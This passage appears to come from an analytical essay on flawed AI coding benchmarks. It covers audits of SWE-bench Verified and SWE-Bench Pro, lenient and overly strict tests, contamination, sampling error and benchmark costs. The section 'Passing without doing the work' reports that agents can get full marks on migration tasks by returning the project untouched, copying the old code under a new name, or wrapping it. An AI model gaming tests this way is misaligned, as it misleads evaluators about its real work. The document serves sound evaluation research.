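Tangling matters most when the tests cover the unrelated part of a commit, because a model then has to make a change that nobody asked for. Purity filters such as SWE-Refactor's remove many of these commits, but most benchmarks have none. Herbold and colleagues had to exclude 254 of 6,533 bugs (3.9%) because the commits that fixed them also fixed other bugs, which gives a rough idea of how common such commits are.

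### Defective tasks in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was meant to be free of such problems. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500 of them. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

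They found serious defects in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or 82 tasks:

- 49 tasks (35.5%) had tests that insisted on particular details of the implementation.
- 26 tasks (18.8%) had tests for features that the description did not mention.
- 7 tasks (5.1%) had other defects.

An example of an overly strict test is pylint-4551. Pylint, a program that checks Python code, includes a tool called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a program's classes. Python programmers can write `a: str = None` to indicate that `a` should hold text. The issue complains that pyreverse ignores these type hints and asks for diagrams that show something like `a : String`. One of the hidden test files contains this line:

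```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The developers added `get_annotation` as part of their fix, but the issue doesn't mention it. If a model puts the same logic in a function called `read_type_hint`, Python cannot find `get_annotation` and stops before running any test in the file, so the model fails even if its diagrams are correct.

SWE-bench's filter for tests that call such new functions missed this task, and so did the engineers who reviewed it for SWE-bench Verified.

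The audit's example of a test for unstated features, sympy-18199, comes from a tangled pull request. SymPy is a Python library for mathematics. Its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for values of *x* that solve

xⁿ ≡ a (mod p)

which means that xⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. If *a* is a multiple of *p*, then *x* = 0 is a solution, but the function did not return it. The issue gives the example `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`. A model can solve this problem by checking whether *p* divides *a* and adding 0 to the results.

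But the pull request resolved three issues. It also made the function work for composite values of *p*, such as 15. The task description covers only the missing zero, while the tests cover all three issues. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two issues. A model that has memorized the pull request has an advantage on such a task, as the `edit_only` case showed.

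### Defective tasks in SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. In July 2026 it published an audit of that benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. The flagged tasks then went through two reviews.

In one review, AI agents ran tests and read the surrounding code to see whether the project's conventions resolved an apparent ambiguity. A researcher then read the agents' summaries and made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other review, five software engineers examined each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

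The engineers and the agents disagreed most about lenient tests. Poor test coverage was the engineers' most common choice of main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

OpenAI summarised the two results as about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) criticises the company for publishing its findings on both benchmarks without saying how it had labelled each task. Outsiders therefore cannot check its judgements or recalculate scores excluding the broken tasks.

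A model can sometimes pass a broken task. The best model had scored 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks were broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have guessed the missing details, remembered them or benefited from lenient tests.

### How the choice of tasks affects the estimates

The 59.4% defect rate applies only to SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 often failed. Overly strict tests cause failures, so they are bound to be more common among those tasks than in the rest of the benchmark. The audits therefore don't show that 59.4% of the whole benchmark is defective, or that SWE-Bench Pro is only half as bad. The minimum for SWE-bench Verified is 16.4%, which is the share the 82 defective tasks would make up if the other 362 were all sound.

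The audit's choice of tasks also makes lenient tests hard to find. It left out tasks that o3 solved consistently, which probably included most tasks with lenient tests.

The percentages for SWE-Bench Pro refer to the whole public set, but the reviewers looked closely at only 286 tasks, all flagged by the filter. They would have missed any broken tasks among the other 445, which would make the true share higher. But seeing only flagged tasks may have made them too quick to call a task broken. Including some unflagged tasks without telling the reviewers would have shown how often they found fault with sound ones.

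Aggarwal and Hu avoided this selection by examining every task in both benchmarks. They asked whether the tests would pass every reasonable fix written by someone who knew the project and had read the description, but had not seen the tests or the developers' patch. Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, answered on a four-point scale after reading the description and the tests, without running any code or seeing the developers' patch. A score of 1 means the tests closely follow the description, and a score of 4 means they check how the developers wrote their fix. The method flags a task if both models give it at least 3.

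On 206 tasks whose quality was already known, this method flagged 100 of the 112 overspecified tasks, a recall of 89%, and 4 of the 94 sound ones, a false-flag rate of 4%. It flagged 117 tasks (23.4%) in SWE-bench Verified as a whole. How many of those flags are correct depends on *p*, the true share of overspecified tasks:

flagged share = recall × p + false-flag rate × (1 − p)

0.234 = 0.893p + 0.043(1 − p)

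This gives a *p* of about 22.5%. The precision is then 0.893 × 0.225 ÷ 0.234, or about 86%, so roughly 100 of the 117 flags should be correct.

The real precision may be lower, because the 206 tasks were unusually clear cases. Human reviewers had unanimously rejected the tests of many of the bad tasks, and nearly all leading agents had solved the good ones. Agreement between the two models (Cohen's kappa) was 0.82 on these tasks but 0.61 on all of SWE-bench Verified.

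| Benchmark and method | Tasks examined | Found defective | Share of those examined | Share of benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified: engineers | 138 | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |
| Pro: agents and a researcher | 286 | 200 | 69.9% | 27.4% |
| Pro: engineers | 286 | 249 | 87.1% | 34.1% |
| Verified: two models | 500 | 117 | 23.4% | 23.4% |
| Pro: two models | 731 | 258 | 35.3% | 35.3% |

The last two rows cover only overspecified tests, while the others include other defects as well. The figure for Pro could be an underestimate, because the two models caught only 78% of that benchmark's known cases.

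The 30 leading submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. The gap could be because the flagged tasks are harder. To test this, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged tests, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed the originals, and 61% passed.

Loosening a test can also let wrong patches through. When the researchers had the model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Some of the 61% are therefore probably wrong too, but the gap between the two rates suggests that the original tests rejected many correct solutions.

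*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks (66%), a much higher share than the 27.4% that OpenAI's agents flagged. For 223 of the 480, the only task-specific change was to grading files, for example to stop a script from running tests for the whole project. Another 190 tasks (26% of the benchmark) had unstated requirements, contradictions between the description and the tests, or insufficient tests. These are the kinds of defect that OpenAI looked for, and the 26% is close to its agents' figure.

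### Does checking matter more than authorship?

Developers wrote the solutions and most of the tests in both benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified uses the original issues as task descriptions, while SWE-Bench Pro uses text that experts rewrote to make the requirements clear. The two models still flagged more of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks, which suggests that expert rewriting isn't enough to prevent specification gaps. Its larger changes may explain part of the difference, because they contain more details that the tests can check strictly.

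Tasks written from scratch can also have gaps between their instructions and their checks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents on command-line tasks that people wrote for the benchmark. According to *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an audit found that 28 tasks, about a third of the total, needed repair. In 57% of these, the instructions did not match the checks. One task, to speed up a database query, required the database file to remain byte-for-byte identical, but this requirement was missing from the instructions. RefactorBench's `GunzipParams` task is another example.

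Some designers therefore check for gaps directly. For E2E-SWE, Ding and colleagues wrote the hidden tests before the description, then checked each assertion in the tests. If an assertion depended on something the description left open, they either added the requirement or relaxed the test. They also ran agents on each task, and a reviewer decided whether the agent or a flaw in the task caused each failure.

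After one of their engineers corrected a task description, Dan and colleagues gave it to a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch. They added the correction to the benchmark only if the second engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. Claude Opus 5 later solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the new version, so at most four are impossible to pass.

This still does not show that the tests accept every correct solution. If the second engineer had happened to choose "0-0-0" in the Django task, no one would have noticed that the test was too strict. Models can also share the developers' habits. In the validation by Aggarwal and Hu, both judges flagged four supposedly sound tasks, including one that required a list in a particular order and another that required an exact error message. Nearly all leading agents had passed them anyway.

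Reviewers who have read the hidden tests may also fail to notice that a task description leaves out something the tests require. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) describes a benchmark that accepts a description only if three reviewers from different model families all consider it sufficient. The reviewers see the hidden tests but not the gold patch, and the benchmark's designers acknowledge that the descriptions and tests are therefore not independent. An engineer who works from the description alone is more likely to find what is missing.

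On this evidence, careful checking improves label quality more than human authorship does. But none of these studies varied the author and the check separately. A better experiment would have people and models write descriptions for the same commits, put half of each set of descriptions through the same blind check, and count the remaining gaps. It would also show whether model-written descriptions need more checking than human ones.

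Adding missing details to a task description can make the task too easy. One description in SWE-Bench Pro gave away much of the solution by specifying a change to the error handling around `aes256Decrypt` inside the function `decrypt`. Dan and colleagues replaced this with a description of how errors should appear to the rest of the program. Under their rule, a description must state any new behaviour that a hidden test checks, but not how the developers implemented it. They discarded any task with a test that depended on the implementation itself.

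More complete descriptions also change what a benchmark measures. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* distinguishes solving an issue as originally written from following a curated specification. Developers often have to work out what an incomplete bug report means, and a task that spells out every requirement no longer tests this skill.

### When wrong answers pass

A task can have a clear description and still have tests that accept faulty code. Dan and colleagues found an example in Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off. The task is to add a cache, which stores data for quick retrieval, but the tests check only what happens when something goes wrong. A model could pass with a cache that never stores anything and always reports that it found nothing.

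In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how many wrong answers the tests in SWE-bench Verified accept. They added tests for code that the original tests never ran. They also generated plausible but wrong patches and wrote tests to reject them. The original tests had accepted 11,041 patches by leading agents, and the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of these (19.8%). This figure could overstate the problem if some of the added tests were too strict.

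People who write checks specifically for a benchmark also miss things. *Veritas* (2026) reports an audit of 106 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark with hand-written checks. In 36 tasks (34%), the gold patch still received full marks after the auditors removed one block of its changes. Some of the removed blocks may have been unimportant, such as a change to a comment, but in other cases the checks probably didn't cover part of the task.

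Some requirements come up only when other developers review a change. METR found that maintainers would not merge many agent-written patches that pass SWE-bench's tests. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns review requirements into separate tests. A language model collected requests from real code reviews, and an agent planted bugs in Python projects where similar requirements would apply. The agent also wrote the tests, a correct repair, and a repair that fixed the bug but ignored the requirement. People inspected each of the 303 tasks that passed the automatic checks.

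In one task, a program that handles data tables should report an error when it cannot export a certain type of number. The functional test checks that it reports an error. The constraint test, based on a reviewer's request, checks that the message names the unsupported type. A vague message such as "export failed" would pass only the functional test.

Four models produced 644 repairs that passed the functional tests, and 221 of these (34%) failed the constraint tests. The models had received the constraints in writing, so missing instructions don't explain the failures. GPT-5.5, the best of the four, produced 227 repairs that passed the functional tests, and 160 of those also met the constraints.

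When He and colleagues left the constraints out of the instructions, the share of working repairs that violated those constraints rose to about 49%. Those failures are weaker evidence about the models, because the instructions didn't state the requirement. A test for the wording of an error message can therefore be a fair check or a specification gap, depending on what the description says.

The designers chose situations in which a natural repair could fix the bug but break the constraint. Such situations may be less common in ordinary work, so the 34% is not an estimate of how many passing solutions in SWE-bench would fail a code review.

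### Passing without doing the work

In the receipt example, doing nothing would pass the behaviour tests. The same weakness affects much larger changes, such as rewriting a program in another language. Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026) call it "blindness" in *SWE Refactor Bench*, a benchmark unrelated to SWE-Refactor.

 The benchmark has 20 tasks, each of which moves a whole project to a different language, framework, platform or build system.

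The hidden tests come from running the original program and recording its output, so the original passes all of them, and adding more tests cannot change this. An agent can get full marks by returning the project untouched, by copying the old C code into a file with a new name, or by writing a thin Rust wrapper that passes every request to the old C code.

Hong and colleagues therefore grade each attempt in three stages. First, a language model reads both versions and decides whether the migration took place. Next, a program compares how the two versions behave, using 130,118 checks across the 20 tasks. Finally, six AI agents each have an hour to find a difference the checks missed, which they must prove with a test that passes on the original and fails on the new version.

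Eight models at various settings made 520 attempts:

| Result | Attempts |
|---|---|
| No complete migration, and some behaviour checks failed | 150 |
| No complete migration, but every behaviour check passed | 30 |
| Migration complete, but some behaviour checks failed | 252 |
| Every behaviour check passed, but an agent found a difference | 60 |
| Passed all three stages | 28 |

The behaviour checks alone would have passed 118 attempts. A quarter of these had not completed the migration, and about half had completed it but changed the program's behaviour in ways the checks missed.

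Five of the 30 incomplete migrations were not obvious shortcuts. They came from a task to rewrite cmark, a text-formatting program, from C into Rust. These attempts contained new Rust code, but it followed the C code statement by statement and kept its manual memory management, so it lacked the safety that the migration was meant to provide. Whether such a translation counts as a migration is partly a matter of judgement.

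Two researchers assessed 156 attempts without seeing the model's verdicts, and agreed with it on 140. The model was stricter in 14 of the 16 disagreements, but only two of those 14 attempts had passed every behaviour check. The model being too strict is therefore unlikely to explain most of the 30 cases, although the researchers assessed attempts at only six of the 20 tasks.

The agents in the final stage found some very small differences. The original version of go-yaml, a library for reading data files, accepts a comma as the decimal separator in a time, as in `21:59:43,10`. One rewritten version treated the same value as ordinary text. A test for this difference is fair because the instructions require unchanged behaviour, and the rewrite would break any program that relies on the comma. The same test would be unfair in a task that asked only for a working file reader, since the library's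 developers may never have planned to accept commas.

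## What each design costs and what its scores can show

A short equation describes how broken tasks, whether their tests are too strict or too lenient, affect a published score:

observed pass rate = (1 − *b*) × *s* + *b* × *f*

Here *b* is the share of broken tasks, *s* is the model's pass rate on the sound tasks, and *f* is its pass rate on the broken ones. The useful figure is *s*, but a leaderboard shows only the overall pass rate.

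### Why 70% is not a ceiling

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro is 80.3%, which R&D World (2026) lists for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. About 30% of the benchmark's public tasks are broken, and a model that failed all of them could score at most about 70%.

If Mythos 5 solved every sound task, it earned 70 points from them and the other 10.3 from the broken tasks, a pass rate of 34% (10.3 ÷ 30) on the broken ones. If it missed any sound tasks, its pass rate on the broken ones was higher. A model that passed every broken task would need to pass only 72% of the sound ones to reach the same total. A score of 80.3% is therefore compatible with any pass rate on the sound tasks (*s*) from 72% to 100%.

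The limits change somewhat with the estimate of *b*, for which OpenAI published two figures and a rounded summary:

| Who judged the tasks | *b* | Lowest possible *f* | Lowest possible *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and a researcher | 27.4% | 28% | 73% |
| Rounded summary | 30% | 34% | 72% |
| Engineers | 34.1% | 42% | 70% |

Lenient tests explain only part of the 10 points. Poor test coverage was the main problem in 4.1% of tasks by the agents' count and 9.4% by the engineers'. If Mythos 5 had passed all of these tasks and every sound one, it would have scored 76.7% by the agents' count or 75.3% by the engineers'. Its actual score was higher, so it must also have passed at least 26 tasks (agents' count) or 37 tasks (engineers' count) whose tests were too strict or whose descriptions were incomplete or misleading.

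A model can pass some of these tasks by guessing. In the pylint task from SWE-bench Verified, for example, `get_annotation` is a fairly natural name for a function that reads a type annotation. A model can also pass by reproducing a memorized copy of the developers' solution. And some of the tasks may not be broken. The engineers' judgements matched only 74% of the defect categories that the agents flagged, so reviewers can disagree about what is wrong with a task.

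SWE-bench Verified is an even clearer example of a model scoring above such a ceiling. OpenAI's audit found 82 defective tasks, which it called "extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human". They make up 16.4% of the benchmark, which would put the ceiling at 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the leading model could have failed all 82. By June 2026, Mythos 5 had reached 95.5%, so it must have passed at least 60 of the defective tasks.

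Either Mythos 5 had memorized or guessed many unstated details, or the audit underestimated what a good programmer could infer. The score alone doesn't show which. Gains above 83.6% came at least partly from tasks where success is hard to interpret, so they are poor evidence of better programming.

### When a ranking survives

Contamination fits into a similar equation. Let *r* be the share of a model's failures that memory turns into successes:

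observed pass rate = *s* + *r* × (1 − *s*)

Suppose model A can solve 60% of a benchmark without remembering anything, and model B can solve 55%. These invented numbers show what memory does to their scores:

| Failures turned into successes | A's score | B's score | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 55% | A by 5 points |
| 20% for both models | 68% | 64% | A by 4 points |
| 20% for B only | 60% | 64% | B by 4 points |

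In the second row, both scores are too high, but the models are still ranked correctly. In the third row, the ranking is wrong. If A remembers nothing, B can match A's score by remembering solutions to only one in nine (11%) of the tasks it would otherwise fail.

Broken tasks affect scores in the same way. If models A and B pass equal shares of them, A's lead shrinks but remains. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a 5-point lead on the sound tasks becomes 3.5 points overall. B can overtake A if its code uses more of the names that the hidden tests require.

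A ranking is therefore safe if every model benefits about equally, but this is doubtful when the benefit comes from memorized answers. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, for example, some Claude models copied much more from public projects than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Comparisons over time are riskier still, because a newer model usually has a later training cut-off, so its training data is more likely to include an old benchmark's answers. Some of its apparent progress may therefore come from memorization.

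Results for four models in *SWE-at-Scale* show how much the choice of benchmark matters in practice. DeepSWE, the second row, consists of tasks that experts wrote from scratch:

| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | GLM-5.3-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 91.8% | 69.6% | 94.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSWE | 54.4% | 24.3% | 63.4% | 58.7% |
| Bugs planted by GPT-5.4-mini | 75.2% | 56.0% | 59.1% | 66.8% |

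GPT-5.4-mini comes last in every row, as it does on all the other model-written sets in the study, but the score levels vary between rows. A reader who saw only the SWE-bench Verified scores would think three of the models could do nearly everything.

The order of the top models also changes. Qwen and GLM swap places between the first two rows, but DeepSWE has only 113 tasks, so their 4.7-point gap there could be chance. DeepSeek's move from third place on both human-made benchmarks to first on the planted bugs is harder to dismiss as chance. Self-bias can't explain it, because DeepSeek did not plant these bugs. DeepSeek may be better at finding small, deliberate errors than at the work in the other two sets.

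A ranking can also reverse when the standard for a right answer changes. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports two scores for the same tasks. On the basic score, GPT-5.5 leads Claude Fable 5 by 56.8% to 46.5%. The second score also takes into account a judge's view of the code's taste and the design preferences in each task's rubric. On that score, Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 by 29.1% to 15.9%. Neither ranking is wrong, because the two scores measure different things. The second is more relevant to refactoring, where the goal is a better design.

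### How many tasks are enough

Even a benchmark with perfect labels is only a sample of the tasks that a designer could have chosen. For a model with pass rate *p* on *n* independent tasks, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

At a pass rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is plus or minus 9.8 percentage points for 100 tasks and 3.0 points for SWE-Refactor's 1,099. The margin for the difference between two models is about 1.4 times as large, or about 14 points for 100 tasks and 4 points for SWE-Refactor. The comparison is usually somewhat more precise than that because both models attempt the same tasks.

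With 100 tasks each, CodeTaste and RefactorBench can separate strong models from weak ones, but not models with similar scores. On CodeTaste, GPT-5.2's answers passed the tests on 76.0% of the instructed tasks, with a published margin of error of 8.5 points. SWE-Refactor can detect smaller differences, though not the 1.7 points between DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. Its margin of error is wider than 3 points when generalising to other Java projects, because 27% of its tasks come from Guava and resemble one another.

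Running each task more often doesn't make up for having few tasks. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark of ten tasks from private code that the company licensed from other businesses. The company tested eight combinations of model and agent software, each with eight attempts per task, for a total of 640 attempts. The best combination, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. That figure is fairly precise for those ten tasks, but as an estimate for business software in general, it could be off by as much as 30 points.

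Adding tasks reduces only sampling error. If 30% of the labels are broken, a benchmark ten times as large gives a more precise estimate of the same distorted score.

### What the tasks cost

Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the margin of error, so the price of a task largely determines how precise a benchmark can be.

Planting flaws by machine is cheap. The SWE-smith tasks cost less than three cents each. SmellBench needed far more computation per task, because an agent had to understand a project well enough to damage its design. Lin and colleagues report that each case took about 2 million tokens, or close to 600 million for all 294. Most of these were cached tokens, which the model had already processed and providers charge less for. At an assumed average of $1 per million tokens, the whole benchmark would have cost about $600.

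Testing models on the tasks can cost as much as making them. Lin and colleagues ran each combination of agent and model only once because of the expense, so they could not measure how much scores vary between runs.

*CodeTaste* stops at 100 tasks partly because of the price of an attempt, which it says is often more than $10. The averages it reports are lower: $5.17 for GPT-5.2 with full instructions, $3.46 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $0.59 for GPT-5.1 Codex Mini. The spending limit holds these averages down, but few attempts reached it. Running GPT-5.2 once on all the instructed tasks cost about $517. Setting up the 100 test environments cost slightly less, at most $500 at up to $5 each, not counting candidates that were later discarded.

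Programs build most of SWE-Refactor without paid models or annotators, but the benchmark covers a narrow range of tasks. *CodeTaste* reports that the average SWE-Refactor solution changes 52 lines in 1.1 files. Making the benchmark larger would be easy, but more tasks of the same six types would not test whether a model can split up a badly designed class.

RefactorBench's solutions are not much longer, at 68 lines, but they cover 4.3 files on average. Its main expense was the programmers' time. Suppose one task takes a programmer a day and costs $800. Then 100 tasks cost $80,000, and cutting the margin of error from 10 points to 5 would take another 300 tasks and $240,000. This helps explain why handmade benchmarks tend to stay small.

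### Tasks that experts write from scratch

After finding many broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI called in July 2026 for new benchmarks "built by experienced software developers specifically to test model capabilities". The start-up Datacurve had already released one, DeepSWE, on 26 May 2026, with 113 tasks set in 91 open-source projects and five programming languages. According to the research group Epoch AI, the tasks are written from scratch and nobody has submitted the solutions to the projects. A model may know the surrounding code, but when DeepSWE was released, there were no public commits from which it could have memorized the solutions.

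*Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes a task in which a model extends the programming language ABS so that list slices can have a step, for example to take every second item. Each task has a hand-written checking program that tests how the finished software behaves instead of checking for a particular implementation. According to VentureBeat, the tasks need roughly five times as much code as those in SWE-Bench Pro, although their descriptions are shorter.

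On the DeepSWE (2026) leaderboard for 20 June, Claude Fable 5 is first with 70%, at an average of $21.63 per task, and GPT-5.5 is second with 67%, at $7.23. Each model attempts every task four times, so evaluating Fable 5 cost nearly $10,000 and evaluating GPT-5.5 cost about $3,300.

The published margins of error, 4 and 6 points, are too narrow for most purposes because they cover only the variation between runs. If they also accounted for the choice of tasks, the margin for a score of 70% on 113 tasks could be as much as 8 points. Fable 5 cost three times as much and led by 3 points, which is too small a lead to show that it is the better model.

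Datacurve also compared its checks with those of SWE-Bench Pro. It drew 30 tasks from each benchmark, had ten model configurations attempt every task three times, and asked a language model to judge whether each answer really worked:

| | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that the checks accepted | 8.5% | 0.3% |
| Correct answers that the checks rejected | 24% | 1.1% |

At these error rates, a model that correctly solves 70% of the tasks would score about 56% on SWE-Bench Pro (0.70 × 0.76 + 0.30 × 0.085) and 69% on DeepSWE.

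However, these rates can't hold for every model. If the checks rejected 24% of every model's correct answers, even a perfect model would score only 76% on SWE-Bench Pro, less than Mythos 5 achieved. The 30 tasks may have been unusually bad, or stronger models may be better at producing answers the tests accept. Datacurve also has an interest in the outcome, and no human experts checked the verdicts.

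In the *Veritas* audit of DeepSWE, incomplete reference solutions passed the checks for about a third of the tasks. This doesn't directly contradict the 0.3% figure, since real models may rarely leave out the parts that were missing from those solutions.

In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) ran each of the 113 reference solutions against its own checking program, which took less than an hour and cost under a dollar. All of them failed at first because Kim's machine lacked a component, and four still failed after Kim installed it, even when run alone. Kim could not tell whether the tasks were broken, the tests unreliable or the software environment out of date. If no model can pass these four, they lower a score by at most 3.5 points, which is a small defect compared with SWE-Bench Pro's. A later version of DeepSWE keeps the same tasks but updates the environments, which may have fixed some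 of the four.

Kim also searched for a requested function, `matchEach`, and found no trace of it in the project's code, issues or pull requests. This supports the claim of originality for one of the 113 tasks.

Datacurve has published the tasks with their reference solutions, so companies can train later models on them. A high score is good evidence of skill for a model that finished training before 26 May 2026, but weaker evidence for each later generation.

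DeepSWE is of limited use for refactoring. clawdbytes (2026), an anonymous news digest, points out that it contains few refactoring tasks and no Java or C++. Experts could fill both gaps with the same method, but refactoring tasks would need checks on the code's structure as well as its behaviour, and RefactorBench shows how easily hand-written structural checks reject good answers.

Even a carefully made benchmark may not stay in use for long. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, replaced a subset of SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE, according to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. In October, it replaced DeepSWE with FrontierCode, from the software company Cognition. The reason was not necessarily that DeepSWE had become too easy, since Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page, which covers 36,289 results from 68 test subjects, marks the benchmark as not saturated.

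The current version of FrontierCode combines several of the designs. Its 132 tasks, which Cognition has not released, are changes to real open-source projects. Grading depends on whether a maintainer would merge the change. According to Artificial Analysis, an answer scores zero if it fails any essential check. Otherwise it gets at least 70%, and less important criteria decide the remaining 30%. Models may use the internet, but an answer scores zero if the model looked up the original pull request. These measures address lookup and shallow tests, but a model could still remember the original change, which is public.

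### The designs side by side

The table compares the four main refactoring benchmarks with DeepSWE. The last column gives the strongest claim that a good score supports by itself.

| Benchmark and design | New content | Label checks | Realism | Coverage | Cost | Claim a score can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Refactor: programs mine commits | None: code and solutions are public | Compiler, tests and RefactoringMiner; people read 200 tasks | Real changes, but only pure ones | 1,099 tasks; Java; six types | Mostly computing time | The model can carry out small, clearly specified Java refactorings, possibly with help from memory |
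| CodeTaste: a model turns large commits into tasks | New descriptions; public solutions | Tests and model-written rules; an expert read 30 rules | Real changes of unusual size | 100 tasks; six languages | Up to $5 per environment; about $0.60 to $5 per attempt | The model can carry out a large refactoring that someone has described in detail |
| RefactorBench: a model suggests, programmers write | New, unpublished solutions | Hand-written structural tests that never run the code | Plausible changes that no project asked for | 100 tasks; Python | Programmers' time | The model can follow an instruction across several files; little room left to compare strong models |
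| SmellBench: a model plants flaws | New flaws; public solutions | Up to ten tests per method; a model as judge | Artificial flaws in real code | 294 tasks; Python; seven flaws | About 2 million tokens per task | The model removes certain planted flaws more fully than other models do |
| DeepSWE: experts write everything | New tasks and solutions, public since May 2026 | Hand-written behaviour checks; four reference solutions failed them | Invented requests in real projects | 113 tasks; five languages; little refactoring | Experts' time; $7 to $22 per attempt for the two leaders | A model trained before the release can build substantial features it has not seen |
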